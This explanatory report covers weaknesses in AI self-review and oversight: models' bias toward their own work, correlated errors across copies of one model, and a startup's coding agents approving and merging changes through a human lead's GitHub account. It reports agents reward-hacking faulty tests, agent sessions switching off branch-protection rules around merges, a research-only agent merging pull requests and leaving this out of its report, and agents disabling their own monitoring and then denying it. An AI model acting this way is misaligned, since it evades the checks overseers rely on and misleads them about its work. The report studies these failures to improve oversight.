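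Khullar and colleagues asked a model to rate a patch in a fresh context, telling it that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. The average ratings usually stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. Ratings shifted by a large amount only when the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output.

Telling a model that work is its own probably has a modest effect on the score it gives, and doesn't always raise it. Chae and colleagues told ten judges that a set of story elements was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". All ten gave higher scores under the first label, whether or not it was true, by an average of 0.43 points on a seven-point scale. As a share of the scale, that is close to the half point that Khullar and colleagues treated as small. When the judges rated research proposals,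 the "own" label raised scores for novelty but slightly lowered them for feasibility.

Models also seem to process their own text differently even when nobody tells them whose it is. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured how certain Llama 3.1 70B was of each next piece of text as it read its own answers and those of four other models. It was more certain when reading its own answers, and separately more certain when an answer appeared in the model's turn of the conversation. The version without conversational training showed no special response to its own answers. The greater certainty may partly explain self-attribution bias, but the paper measured certainty, not ratings.

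Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating the risk of its own code. The bias showed no consistent trend, though it sometimes weakened with longer reasoning. They suggest this happens because long reasoning between the work and the rating makes the work look less like something the model has just produced.

### A threshold that fails in use

Many developers test a monitor on a fixed collection of examples, because they can label the examples once and reuse them for every model. If the monitor will judge its own work in use, this off-policy test can make the monitor look much better than it is.

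Suppose a developer wants a coding agent to merge its own patches whenever it rates them 7 or higher out of 10. To test this rule, the developer collects 100 correct and 100 faulty patches by other models and inserts each into a conversation as the agent's earlier message. Once deployed, the agent rates patches it wrote itself. Assume that it rates correct patches the same as in the test, but rates many faulty ones two points higher. These numbers are invented.

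| Rating | Correct patches | Faulty patches by other models | Faulty patches by the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 1 | 70 | 45 |
| 5–6 | 4 | 27 | 25 |
| 7–8 | 35 | 3 | 27 |
| 9–10 | 60 | 0 | 3 |

In the test, the rule accepts 95% of correct patches and 3% of faulty ones, but in use it accepts 30% of faulty ones. If the agent writes 1,000 patches and a fifth of them are faulty, the developer expects the rule to accept about 6 faulty patches, but it accepts 60. With the ratings grouped as in the table, AUROC falls from 0.98 to 0.91, about as far as in the experiment. A drop in AUROC that looks modest can therefore accompany ten times as many false accepts.

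The developer may not notice. The agent now approves 820 patches instead of the expected 766, so they could easily think it has started writing better code.

Raising the threshold to 9 would bring false accepts back to 3%, but the agent would merge only 60% of its correct patches. AUROC fell because the ratings of faulty patches rose into the range of correct ones, so no threshold can separate the two groups as well as before. If every rating had risen by the same amount, AUROC would not have changed, and a higher threshold would have fixed the problem without rejecting more correct patches.

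A better test would use patches the agent has just written, in the same conversation format as in deployment, with independent tests to determine which ones work. This takes more work, because the developer must generate and label new patches for every new model. The alternative is to change the format so that the agent no longer rates work in the conversation where it was written.

### Errors a model can fix but doesn't

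A self-reviewing agent also has to find specific errors, not just give an overall rating. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) puts the same mistake in either the user's message or the model's own reply and measures how often the model still reaches the right answer. In one example, the user asks for 1 + 1. The model corrects the mistake when the user proposes 3 as the answer, but ends its turn without correcting it when the researcher inserts "The answer is 3" at the start of the model's reply.

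Tsui defined the blind spot as

1 − (success rate with the error in the model's reply) ÷ (success rate with the error in the user's message)

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message but only 28% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average blind spot across 14 open models without special training in reasoning was 64.5%. Since the errors are identical, a lack of knowledge can't explain the gap.

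The models could already correct these errors but needed a little help to do so. Adding the word "Wait" after the inserted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. Tsui traces the blind spot to training examples, which mostly show polished answers and seldom show people correcting their own mistakes. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples of step-by-step reasoning, which do contain such corrections, reduced its blind spot by 76%. Models trained for reasoning had a small blind spot or a negative one, meaning they handled errors better in their own replies than elsewhere.

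Most leading models now reason before they answer, so the 64.5% figure is probably a poor guide to how they behave. It is also a poor estimate of everyday failures, because Tsui inserted the errors. When Tsui moved errors that models had made on their own into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. So models leave uncorrected at least some natural errors that they could fix, but they missed around nine in ten even when the errors appeared in a user's message.

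Tsui's task also differs from a review because Tsui did not ask the models to look for mistakes, whereas Khullar and colleagues explicitly asked for a rating. A model could overcome the blind spot by habitually rereading its work and still rate that work too generously.

Extra reasoning affects the three problems differently. It seems to remove most of the blind spot. Chen and colleagues found that it reduced undeserved self-preference, but when Roytburg and colleagues repeated the test with their control, the benefit was inconsistent and some Qwen models got worse. It did not consistently reduce self-attribution bias. Switching to a reasoning model is therefore not enough to make self-review safe.

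### Reviewing in a fresh context

The most obvious remedy is to copy the finished work into a new conversation and ask for the review there. Khullar and colleagues tested this on the code-correctness task in their fresh-context condition, which produced the AUROC of 0.99. The remedy needs no new model or training. Developers may still prefer to ask for the review in the same conversation, because a follow-up question is easy to add and can reuse earlier computation.

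*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested a broader kind of review, with less encouraging results. Song used Claude Opus 4.6 to produce 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and planted five errors in each. The same model then reviewed them under four conditions. Song scored the reviews with F1, which combines the share of reported problems that were real with the share of planted errors found. A perfect review scores 100%.

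| What the reviewer saw | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Only the finished work | 28.6% |
| The full history of producing it | 27.1% |
| The finished work and the original instructions | 23.8% |
| The full history and a first review, for a second look | 21.7% |

A fresh review clearly beat a second review in the same session, but the 1.5-point difference between a fresh review and a single review in the same session could easily be chance. The first version of Song's paper had reported a significant advantage over the single review too. Song later excluded one of the three self-review runs because its records might not be the model's unedited output, and the advantage was no longer significant.

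The experiment may understate the benefit of a fresh context. The errors were planted rather than made by the model, so the self-reviews were partly off-policy, and Khullar and colleagues found that self-attribution bias is usually weaker in off-policy reviews. Song also ran every review in a new session, so the model may have read the production history as supplied text rather than as its own earlier turns. That would make the conditions more alike than they appear.

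Even so, the fresh reviewer found only 27% of the planted errors. A new context can remove a reason to be lenient, but it doesn't supply the skill or effort needed to find faults. TeamBench's verifiers approved about half of the failing work they judged, even though another agent had written it.

A fresh context removes the earlier turns, including the reasoning that led to a bad choice, so the model no longer appears to have committed itself. The work still has the model's style, though, and a reviewer may still favour text that is familiar to it. A fresh context also doesn't correct mistaken beliefs that the model brings to every conversation, such as a wrong idea of how a programming library behaves. Labels have a modest effect, and leaving out the author's name is an easy extra precaution.

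It is unknown how much the remedy matters in long jobs. Khullar and colleagues describe their datasets and prompts as simple, and they didn't study agents that work through many turns. In a long session, software often replaces old turns with a summary to save space. The summary might weaken the bias by removing the model's original output, or preserve it by describing the work as finished and correct. They also had few cases in which a model took an extremely harmful action on its own, so they say it is unclear how large the effect would be in such cases in real use.

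A reviewer also needs the user's original request, to know what the work was for. In the earlier login example, the code counts 30 days from the login when it should count from the last visit. A fresh copy of the model that sees only the code may find nothing wrong with it, because it does count 30 days. If the lead agent describes the feature as "a 30-day login" instead of passing on the user's request, the reviewer will check the code against the lead's misunderstanding.

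## Why a second copy of the same model is a weaker check

Moving a review to a fresh context can remove self-attribution bias, but a second copy of the same model still has the training that produced the mistake. Suppose an agent writes software for a car park that charges by the hour, and the software calculates each stay by subtracting the clock time at entry from the clock time at exit. On the night the clocks go back, a driver who arrives at 12:30 a.m. and stays two hours leaves at 1:30 a.m. and pays for only one. A second agent, with its own account, instructions and context, reviews the code. If it runs on the same model, it will probably overlook clock changes for the same reason the first agent did.

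### Hard inputs and joint failures

Engineers met this problem decades ago in N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of the programs' outputs. They hoped the versions would fail independently, in which case two versions that each failed once in 1,000 runs would fail together only once in a million.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why this is usually too optimistic, even if the teams never communicate. For each input x, let θ(x) be the share of programmers whose version would fail on it. Two versions picked at random both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

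P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

Here E is the average over inputs, and Var is the variance, which measures how much θ differs from one input to another. The first term is what the joint failure rate would be if failures were independent. The variance is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others, so in that case separately written versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

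A language model's output varies from run to run, so for two copies of one model, θ(x) can be the chance that a single run fails on task x. Suppose most tasks are easy for the model and a few are hard:

| Tasks | Share of all tasks | Chance that one copy fails | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 0.04% |
| Hard | 10% | 60% | 36% |
| All | 100% | 7.8% | 3.6% |

If the two copies failed independently, both would fail on 0.078², or about 0.6%, of tasks. The true rate is six times as high, and nearly all of these joint failures are on the hard tasks. When one copy fails, the other also fails 47% of the time, because the first failure is a sign that the task is hard.

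A second copy still helps if a mistake gets through only when both copies fail, cutting the failure rate from 7.8% to 3.6%. But under majority voting, adding copies can raise the failure rate. Three copies fail on 6.6% of tasks, compared with 1.7% if they were independent, and five do slightly worse than three. As the number of copies grows, the failure rate approaches 10%, higher than the 7.8% for a single copy, because the majority is usually wrong on the hard tasks.

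Eckhardt and Lee give similar examples. In one, the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the designers want a system that fails less than once in a billion. If the versions failed independently, five would be enough, but under Eckhardt and Lee's model it takes 17. They had no measurements of how difficulty varies across inputs, so they had to assume a pattern.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to versions developed by deliberately different methods, each with its own hard inputs. For methods A and B, the formula becomes

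P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance is positive if tasks that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. Suppose B fails on 8.5% of the tasks that are easy for A but only 1.5% of the hard ones. B's average failure rate is also 7.8%, but A and B now fail together on only 0.24% of tasks, less than half the rate expected if their failures were independent. A checker that is no more accurate than the maker can therefore still be very useful if it tends to fail on different tasks.

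The same formula describes a review if θ_A is the chance that the maker makes a mistake and θ_B is the chance that the checker would miss it. Spotting a mistake may be easier than avoiding it, so θ_B need not equal θ_A even when both agents run on the same model. But there is no obvious reason to expect a second copy to be especially good at the tasks where the first is weak.

### Programs written separately

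Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested independence with 27 students at two American universities. Each student separately wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at a possible missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each one on a million more and compared its output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program.

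Of the 27 programs, six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected if their failures were independent, according to a calculation in Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared mistakes were gaps in the students' reasoning. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student tested for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Students at separate universities made the same mistakes, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several faults that also appeared in other programs. Knight and Leveson cautioned that their result came from one problem. It didn't show that N-version programming never works, only that it may be less reliable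 than it would be if versions failed independently.

Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to coding agents, using 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the 200-test screen. On a million further inputs, two or more of these programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

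Changing vendors often made no difference. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs from different agent products. In 87 of the 158 pairs where both programs sometimes failed, they failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs contained the same geometric error. The specification asked whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these programs measured the circle through all three points, which is sometimes larger than the smallest circle that contains them.

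Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for 10,469 of roughly 18,600 failures. Without that program, single programs would have averaged about 173. Voting removes one program's unusual mistakes much more effectively than mistakes that several programs share.

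### How similar language models' errors are

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured overlap on a much larger scale, using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. Among the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer. Leaving out the other questions keeps two good models from being counted as similar merely because they are usually right.

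On Helm, a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. On HuggingFace's leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points on HuggingFace and 2 on Helm. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

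The random baseline probably exaggerates the problem. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so people would presumably also pick the same wrong answer more often than chance. If the answer key is wrong, every model that knows the right answer appears to make the same mistake, which would make accurate models look especially similar. These objections don't easily explain why models from the same company agree more, since every pair answered the same questions.

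Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy, called chance adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option, given the probabilities each assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy that spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. A score of 0 means the models agree no more often than chance, and a score of 1 means they always agree.

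For example, suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of questions and choose the same wrong answer on another 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or 0.42.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge written answers from 39 models without an answer key. The more similar a model was to the judge, the higher the judge scored it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of the higher scores were deserved, because accurate models resemble an accurate judge. After they controlled for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had done better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions.

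In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made more similar errors, even when they came from different developers. If that continues, a second model will become a less independent check as both models improve. However, these are correlations on multiple-choice tests, and the models date from early 2025 or before. Ron and colleagues' experiment suggests that newer models still share errors, but it covers only one specification.

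A checker that approves many wrong answers may share the maker's blind spots, or it may be lenient with everyone's work. *Verification Mirage* (2026) therefore proposes a stricter test, which hides who wrote each answer and measures whether a checker accepts its own model's wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues used the same logic to control for self-preference.

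### When agents see each other's work

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that programmers worked separately. Agents in a team often read one another's work, which can lead them to make mistakes they would rarely make alone.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, most of them running gpt-5.6-luna. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting a flaw in it. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution would fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer the test expected.

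In the team experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code. An automatic check labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it didn't.

Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% of those who saw an accepted cheat in the record went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Vaid suggests that the acceptance acts as permission and that the record also shows agents a method that works.

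Shared instructions can make many agents more likely to fail in the same way, even if none of them has seen another's work. In the first round of one team experiment, 33% of agents cheated before any contact, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not given the sentence.

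In one experiment, an AI reviewer running on the same model as the workers read their code and decided which label to give it. It approved only one of 172 cheats, so a second copy evidently can be a good check on visible breaches of a stated rule, though the figure doesn't show how often it wrongly rejected honest work. Noticing code that returns a test's expected answer is a different problem from thinking of a case that the maker overlooked, such as the clocks going back. Catching the cheats also did not stop cheating from spreading, since 34% of workers who then saw one in the record cheated too.

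Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw unlabelled code from six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Elsewhere, cheating did carry over from one problem to the next. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so a new context removed most of the difference.

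Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat was labelled as accepted. In one test with an unlabelled cheat in the record, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In another, 82% cheated after a warning when the cheat in the record was labelled as accepted, compared with 20% when it was unlabelled. Vaid recommends running hidden tests and making sure warnings reach the team before any work is labelled as accepted.

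Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another 2026 study found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so one experiment is a poor basis for ranking the models. All of Vaid's tasks involved a faulty test, and the researchers planted the first cheat in most experiments. The agents that copied cheats were workers, so the results don't show that reviewers become lenient after seeing other reviewers approve something, but they are a good reason to collect each reviewer's verdict before showing that reviewer the other verdicts.

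### Ways to make errors differ

The simplest change is to use a reviewer from another developer. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) reused the 30 pieces of work with planted errors from the earlier study of fresh contexts. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had produced the work, together found 42.7% of the errors. One such review and one by another developer's model together found 56.7%.

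That pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so part of the gain may have come from a better reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller outside model, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work. The records of Claude's reviews also lack the raw model output, which makes them hard to check. TeamBench's results for mixed-provider teams are inconclusive, because Kim and colleagues found that the ranking of combinations changed too much between rounds.

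A reviewer also has to be strong enough to see the mistake. In mathematics tests, *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) found that a stronger model's errors were harder for the same checker to catch, whether or not the two models shared weaknesses. A cheap, weaker model from another developer may therefore add less than a second copy of a good model. A model of similar strength from another developer is probably the better choice.

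Giving the checker different information can help even if the model is the same. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes aircraft that estimate speed or altitude with instruments based on different physical principles. It also cites a study of Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software in slightly different states. The second copy kept the system running through 82% of software failures, because many faults appeared only in a particular state.

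That works for faults triggered by unusual conditions, but not for misunderstandings. In another experiment they cite, researchers reran the Knight and Leveson programs with slightly changed inputs after a failure. Depending on the fault, the programs failed again between 0% and 99% of the time. In the car park example, rewording the request to the reviewer would probably not help, but giving the reviewer real entry and exit records from a night when the clocks changed might.

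The evidence for this approach with language models is thin. When Song withheld the original requirements from the outside reviewers, their scores rose by 2 to 3 points for the two weaker models and not at all for the strongest, and there was no test of significance. This change also removed information rather than adding a new source. Keeping parties apart has a drawback too. Boeing decided against writing several versions of the 777's software because separation would have limited communication between software and system engineers, which helps catch mistakes in the requirements.

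The evidence is better for tests that run the work. In Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' experiments, read-only critics that could run their own tests helped coding agents solve more tasks. Running a program shows what it actually does, regardless of what a reviewer expects. But someone still has to choose the tests, and an agent that overlooks clock changes in the code will probably leave them out of the tests too. Tests can also be wrong, as in Vaid's case, where the cheating began with an incorrect test.

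Random tests don't depend on what the maker thinks to test, but they can miss rare failures. A program that fails on 400 inputs in a million has about an 8% chance of failing at least one of 200 random tests. Of the 48 programs that passed Ron and colleagues' screen, 21 later failed on at least one input. Testing several versions in the same way can also make their remaining errors more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off.

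*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives a way to decide whether another copy of the same model is worth paying for. A developer collects wrong outputs from the agent that will do the work and has the reviewer check each one twice. Another model's errors would not show how well the reviewer catches this agent's errors. If the two reviews often miss the same errors, more copies will add little, and the money is better spent on another model family or on tests.

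Of the available checkers, a person differs most from the model, but the evidence that people make better reviewers is mixed. Knight and Leveson's students made the same mistakes as one another, and the people in TeamBench approved almost everything. But Kim, Garg and colleagues cite research in which language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. None of these studies measured how often a person and a model miss the same fault. A person's main advantage may be knowledge that the agents lack. The car park manager, for example, may remember the arguments over parking charges the last time the clocks went back.

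## What approval records show when agents act through people's accounts

When a person reviews an agent's work, most other people learn about the review only from a record. Auditors use these records to confirm that two people took part in a change. But on the platforms software teams use, the record names an account, which an agent may be using.

### Pull requests and branch protection

GitHub is a widely used site where teams store code and review changes to it. A team keeps its shared code on a main branch. To change it, a programmer makes a separate branch, edits the code there, and saves each version as a commit. The programmer then opens a pull request, which proposes merging that branch into main. Colleagues can read the changed lines and comment, request changes or approve.

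GitHub's branch protection rules set conditions for merging into a particular branch. An administrator can require approval from an account other than the author's and a passing result from an automated test, called a required check. GitHub can also dismiss an approval when someone adds another commit, because the reviewer hasn't seen the new version. If a pull request breaks one of these rules, GitHub blocks the merge.

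An approval on GitHub records an account, a version of the code, a verdict and a time. Controls based on separation of duties rely on it as proof that someone other than the author looked at the change. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) points out that this assumes a person is behind every account. That assumption was already unreliable before coding agents. In January 2022, GitHub added a setting to stop its automation service from approving pull requests, because a user could otherwise have a script approve a change that no other user had reviewed (GitHub, 2022). GitHub still allowed these approvals by default to avoid breaking existing workflows.

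A script like that was a way around the rule. With coding agents, the same thing can happen during ordinary work. One agent writes a change, and another reviews it and submits its approval through a developer's account.

### A startup whose agents had no accounts of their own

Manji is the technical lead of Bashi AI, a London startup whose software reads borrowers' confidential financial documents and drafts credit memos. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, an outside examination of how a firm protects its clients' data. Under SOC 2, a firm should authorise, test and approve changes in a controlled way, but it doesn't need two people to review them. As evidence, Bashi AI chose to use approvals of pull requests by someone other than the author. A change could enter the main branch, and a release could enter the live product, only through a pull request that had such an approval and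 had passed the required check.

The engineering team consisted of Manji, who led it, and two software engineers. Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel. An orchestrator session assigned work and ran the merges, a "project-management" session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals, and other sessions wrote code. All of these sessions used Manji's GitHub account, which could open, approve and merge pull requests and change the branch protection. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts.

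The study covers all 786 pull requests that the team merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. An explicit sign of agent involvement, such as a line naming an agent as co-author, appeared in 229. Manji inferred agent involvement in another 428 because they came from the lead account, where agent sessions did nearly all the work. The two groups make up 84% of the total. Saved transcripts were available to check 342 of the inferred cases, and in 330 of those they contained the command that opened the pull request.

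GitHub's records couldn't show which approvals and merges came from agents, so Manji searched the transcripts of about 2,240 sessions for approval and merge commands and matched each command to the GitHub event that followed it. A hand check of 30 matches found one error. Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so the available ones begin on 14 September, two weeks before the team started working under the approval rule.

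From 28 September, the lead account approved 86 of the engineers' pull requests, and an agent session submitted each of those approvals. Excluding merges by a bot that updates outside software packages, the same account made 317 of the 332 merges. All but seven of the 317 trace back to an agent session or a script written by an agent.

The agents were not evading the rule. The lead had set up the workflow, and most of the approvals went through a script that approved only if every check on the exact final version had passed.

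### Recomputing whether the gate held

GitHub was supposed to enforce the rule, but that doesn't prove it always did. Manji therefore recomputed from the stored records whether each merge had met the two main conditions, a prior approval and a prior passing check, both on the version that the team merged. The procedure for one pull request is:

1. Note the author, the time of the merge, and the head, which is the last commit on the pull request's branch.
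2. Collect the approvals that accounts other than the author's submitted before the merge. Leave out any that GitHub dismissed or that the same reviewer replaced with a later review.
3. See whether at least one of these approvals names the head. If none does, the merge fails.
4. Collect every run of the required check on the head that started before the merge. If there are none, the merge fails.
5. Take the run that started last. The merge passes only if that run succeeded and had finished before the merge.

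For example, on 14 October an engineer approved the final version of one pull request at 17:51:59. The required check on that version ran from 18:06:05 to 18:06:30, and the lead account merged it at 18:06:44. This merge passes, but it would have failed if the check had finished 15 seconds later, just after the merge, even though the code would have been identical.

GitHub's interface returns only the latest attempt at each check by default, so the procedure retrieves every attempt so that a rerun can't hide an earlier failure. An approval of an older version doesn't count, because the author could have added anything since. The procedure leaves out two lesser rules, which require a branch to be up to date with main and reviewers' comments to be resolved.

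Because the recomputation doesn't depend on GitHub's enforcement, it found merges made while enforcement was off, merges into unprotected branches, and merges where a tool had misread a test result. It needs about a thousand read-only requests to check 786 pull requests, so a team could run it every night.

### Results by period

Manji divides the history into three periods. In the setup period, to 27 September, administrators could merge without an approval, and they usually did. In the transition period, from 28 September to 2 October, the team worked under the rule but switched enforcement off for individual merges. In the enforced period, from 3 October, enforcement stayed on. The figures again leave out the package-updating bot.

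| Period | Merges | Approved before merging | Approved in the final version | Required check passed | Met both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup | 391 | 127 | 105 | 379 | 103 |
| Transition | 59 | 41 | 41 | 55 | 41 |
| Enforced, all branches | 273 | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 |
| Enforced, main only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 |

In the setup period, most merges failed because nobody but the author had approved them. Another 22 failed because the approval was for an outdated version. Tests were rarely the cause. The company hadn't yet committed to the rule, so these failures don't count as violations.

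The company made most of the transition period's 18 exceptions under a recorded emergency change, while it was dealing with a security problem. Fourteen of the 18 were approved after the merge, and four were never approved. An auditor would probably treat the two groups differently, since many emergency procedures allow approval after the fact.

Four of the exceptions also lacked a passing test, although the change log listed them as passing. Enforcement was off on 1 October, so the team's merge script was the only check. After someone reran a failed job, the script read the pull request's combined status instead of the result of the required check, and treated the tests as passed. The failing test depended on the date and was also failing on main that day. The script now reads the result of the required check.

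Once enforcement stayed on, all 263 merges into main met both conditions. From 28 September, branch protection also dismissed 106 approvals on 84 pull requests because a later commit had changed the code, and 83 of the 84 had a new approval of the final version before they merged.

### What the 71 approvals show

For 192 of the 263 merges into main, the approval came from an engineer's account. For the other 71, or 27%, an agent session submitted the only valid approval through the lead account. In 57 of those 71, the change also showed signs of an agent on the engineer's side. In these cases an agent built the change and an agent submitted the approval, but GitHub's record shows one person checking another.

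Manji reports "71 approvals whose decider cannot be established" and explicitly rejects reading them as 71 changes that no person reviewed. Some of the lead account's approvals passed on a decision the lead had made. For others, the lead left the decision to sessions instructed to review the code as an adversary would. Nobody recorded which were which, and both kinds look the same on GitHub, so the number without a human decision could be small or close to 71.

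The duties were still separate in the narrow sense, because one session wrote each change and another approved it under a different person's account. Each approval also came before the merge, so a veto was still possible. It is unclear whether the lead or the session decided to approve. If it was the session, the second judgement on the change came from another agent rather than another person, and quite possibly from the same model that had written the code.

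By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes had reached the live product. Manji expects an auditor to assume that the technical lead personally approved them, and proposes that the company disclose how it obtained the approvals. Unlike the forged invoices that auditors saw in Dixon, these approval records are genuine, but they can still mislead a reader.

Agents may also have helped review the other 192 merges or submitted some of the approvals. Manji could not rule this out without transcripts from the engineers' computers. In a short survey, one engineer reported using review agents that read the code, run the tests and draft the review. The engineer then checks the agents' findings and decides what to post. This is a real human decision, but a person who checks only what the agents found may miss problems the agents missed.

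Both engineers thought their reviews mattered most when they tested a change against something other than the code, such as boundary values or real data. One found a test that failed in three of five runs on a local computer even though the official check had passed. GitHub records these reviews the same way it records the re-approval of an unaltered change after a routine branch update, which the same engineer rated as "close to zero effort".

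The gate also counts a conditional approval as a full approval. On 16 October, an engineer approved two agent-built pull requests on condition that someone fix a figure that would otherwise pass as valid. The lead account merged both without the fix. The engineer would have had to request changes to block the merges until the figure was fixed.

### Seven merges in 58 seconds

Branch protection covered only main and the production branch. Agents at Bashi AI often built a large change as a stack, a chain of pull requests in which only the bottom one targets main directly and each of the others builds on the branch of the one below.

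By 14 October, agent sessions had finished a visual redesign of the product as a stack of eight changes. One engineer approved all eight between 17:05 and 17:15 that day, each with a written review. The orchestrator then used a single command to merge the upper seven, from the top down, in 58 seconds.

The approvals went stale as the command ran. Merging the top pull request into the one below changed the lower one's code, so its approval was for an outdated version, and the required check hadn't run on the new version. The command merged it anyway, which changed the next one down, and so on. Only the first of the seven merges had both an approval and a check for the current version. The checks on the other six all passed, but they started about 8 to 11 minutes after the merges, too late to block them.

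No rule forbade this. The company had deliberately left working branches outside the gate, and the combined change of 1,325 lines in 56 files still had to pass the gate before reaching main. GitHub dismissed the engineer's earlier approval of the bottom pull request because its code had changed. The engineer approved the new version, the check passed, and the pull request merged into main at 18:06:44. This is the merge used earlier as an example of a pass.

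So the six failures weaken the evidence more than the product. An auditor who reads the history will see seven merges by the technical lead, six of them on outdated approvals, although an agent planned and made them all. The final approval also covers the whole redesign, and nobody can tell from the records whether the engineer read the combined version as closely as the eight parts. Such commands were routine at Bashi AI, and this one finished long before anyone could have objected, though a person could have typed the same command.

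### Authority over the gate

An approval rule is only as strong as the limits on who can change it, which is why Clark and Wilson didn't let users edit their own permissions. At Bashi AI, a session could use the same account to approve a change and to suspend the approval rule.

Sessions used that power repeatedly. On 25 September, one session extended the rule to administrators. About an hour later, another session exempted them again, and that session and its workers merged nine pull requests as administrators before ending the exemption. On 29 September, a script set the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request, and restored the number ten seconds later. From 30 September, the merge script removed the enforcement before individual merges and restored it immediately afterwards.

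Agent sessions issued every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts. Most of these changes fell under the recorded emergency, so they don't show that the agents acted against anyone's wishes. Any changes that people made through GitHub's website wouldn't appear in the transcripts. The sessions kept the same account in the enforced period and could have switched the rule off again, so the perfect score on main depended partly on their not doing so. A rule that the agent doing the work can switch off is closer to a prompt-only role than to an enforced one, even though software enforces it.

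Instructions were a weak substitute for enforced limits. In August, a worker agent whose instructions limited it to research merged two pull requests and replaced another with a new one. The agent left this out of its report, and the team found out from a routine query. After incidents like this, the team wrote corrections into files for later sessions to read. Of 45 corrections written between 21 September and 8 October, only three were fully backed by a mechanism and seven were partly backed by one. The other 35 were only instructions, which a session would see only if someone gave it the file. A model helped sort the 45 corrections and nobody repeated the sorting, so the split is approximate.

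The problem extends beyond approval rules to monitoring. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, and that one of them later denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### One firm, studied by its technical lead

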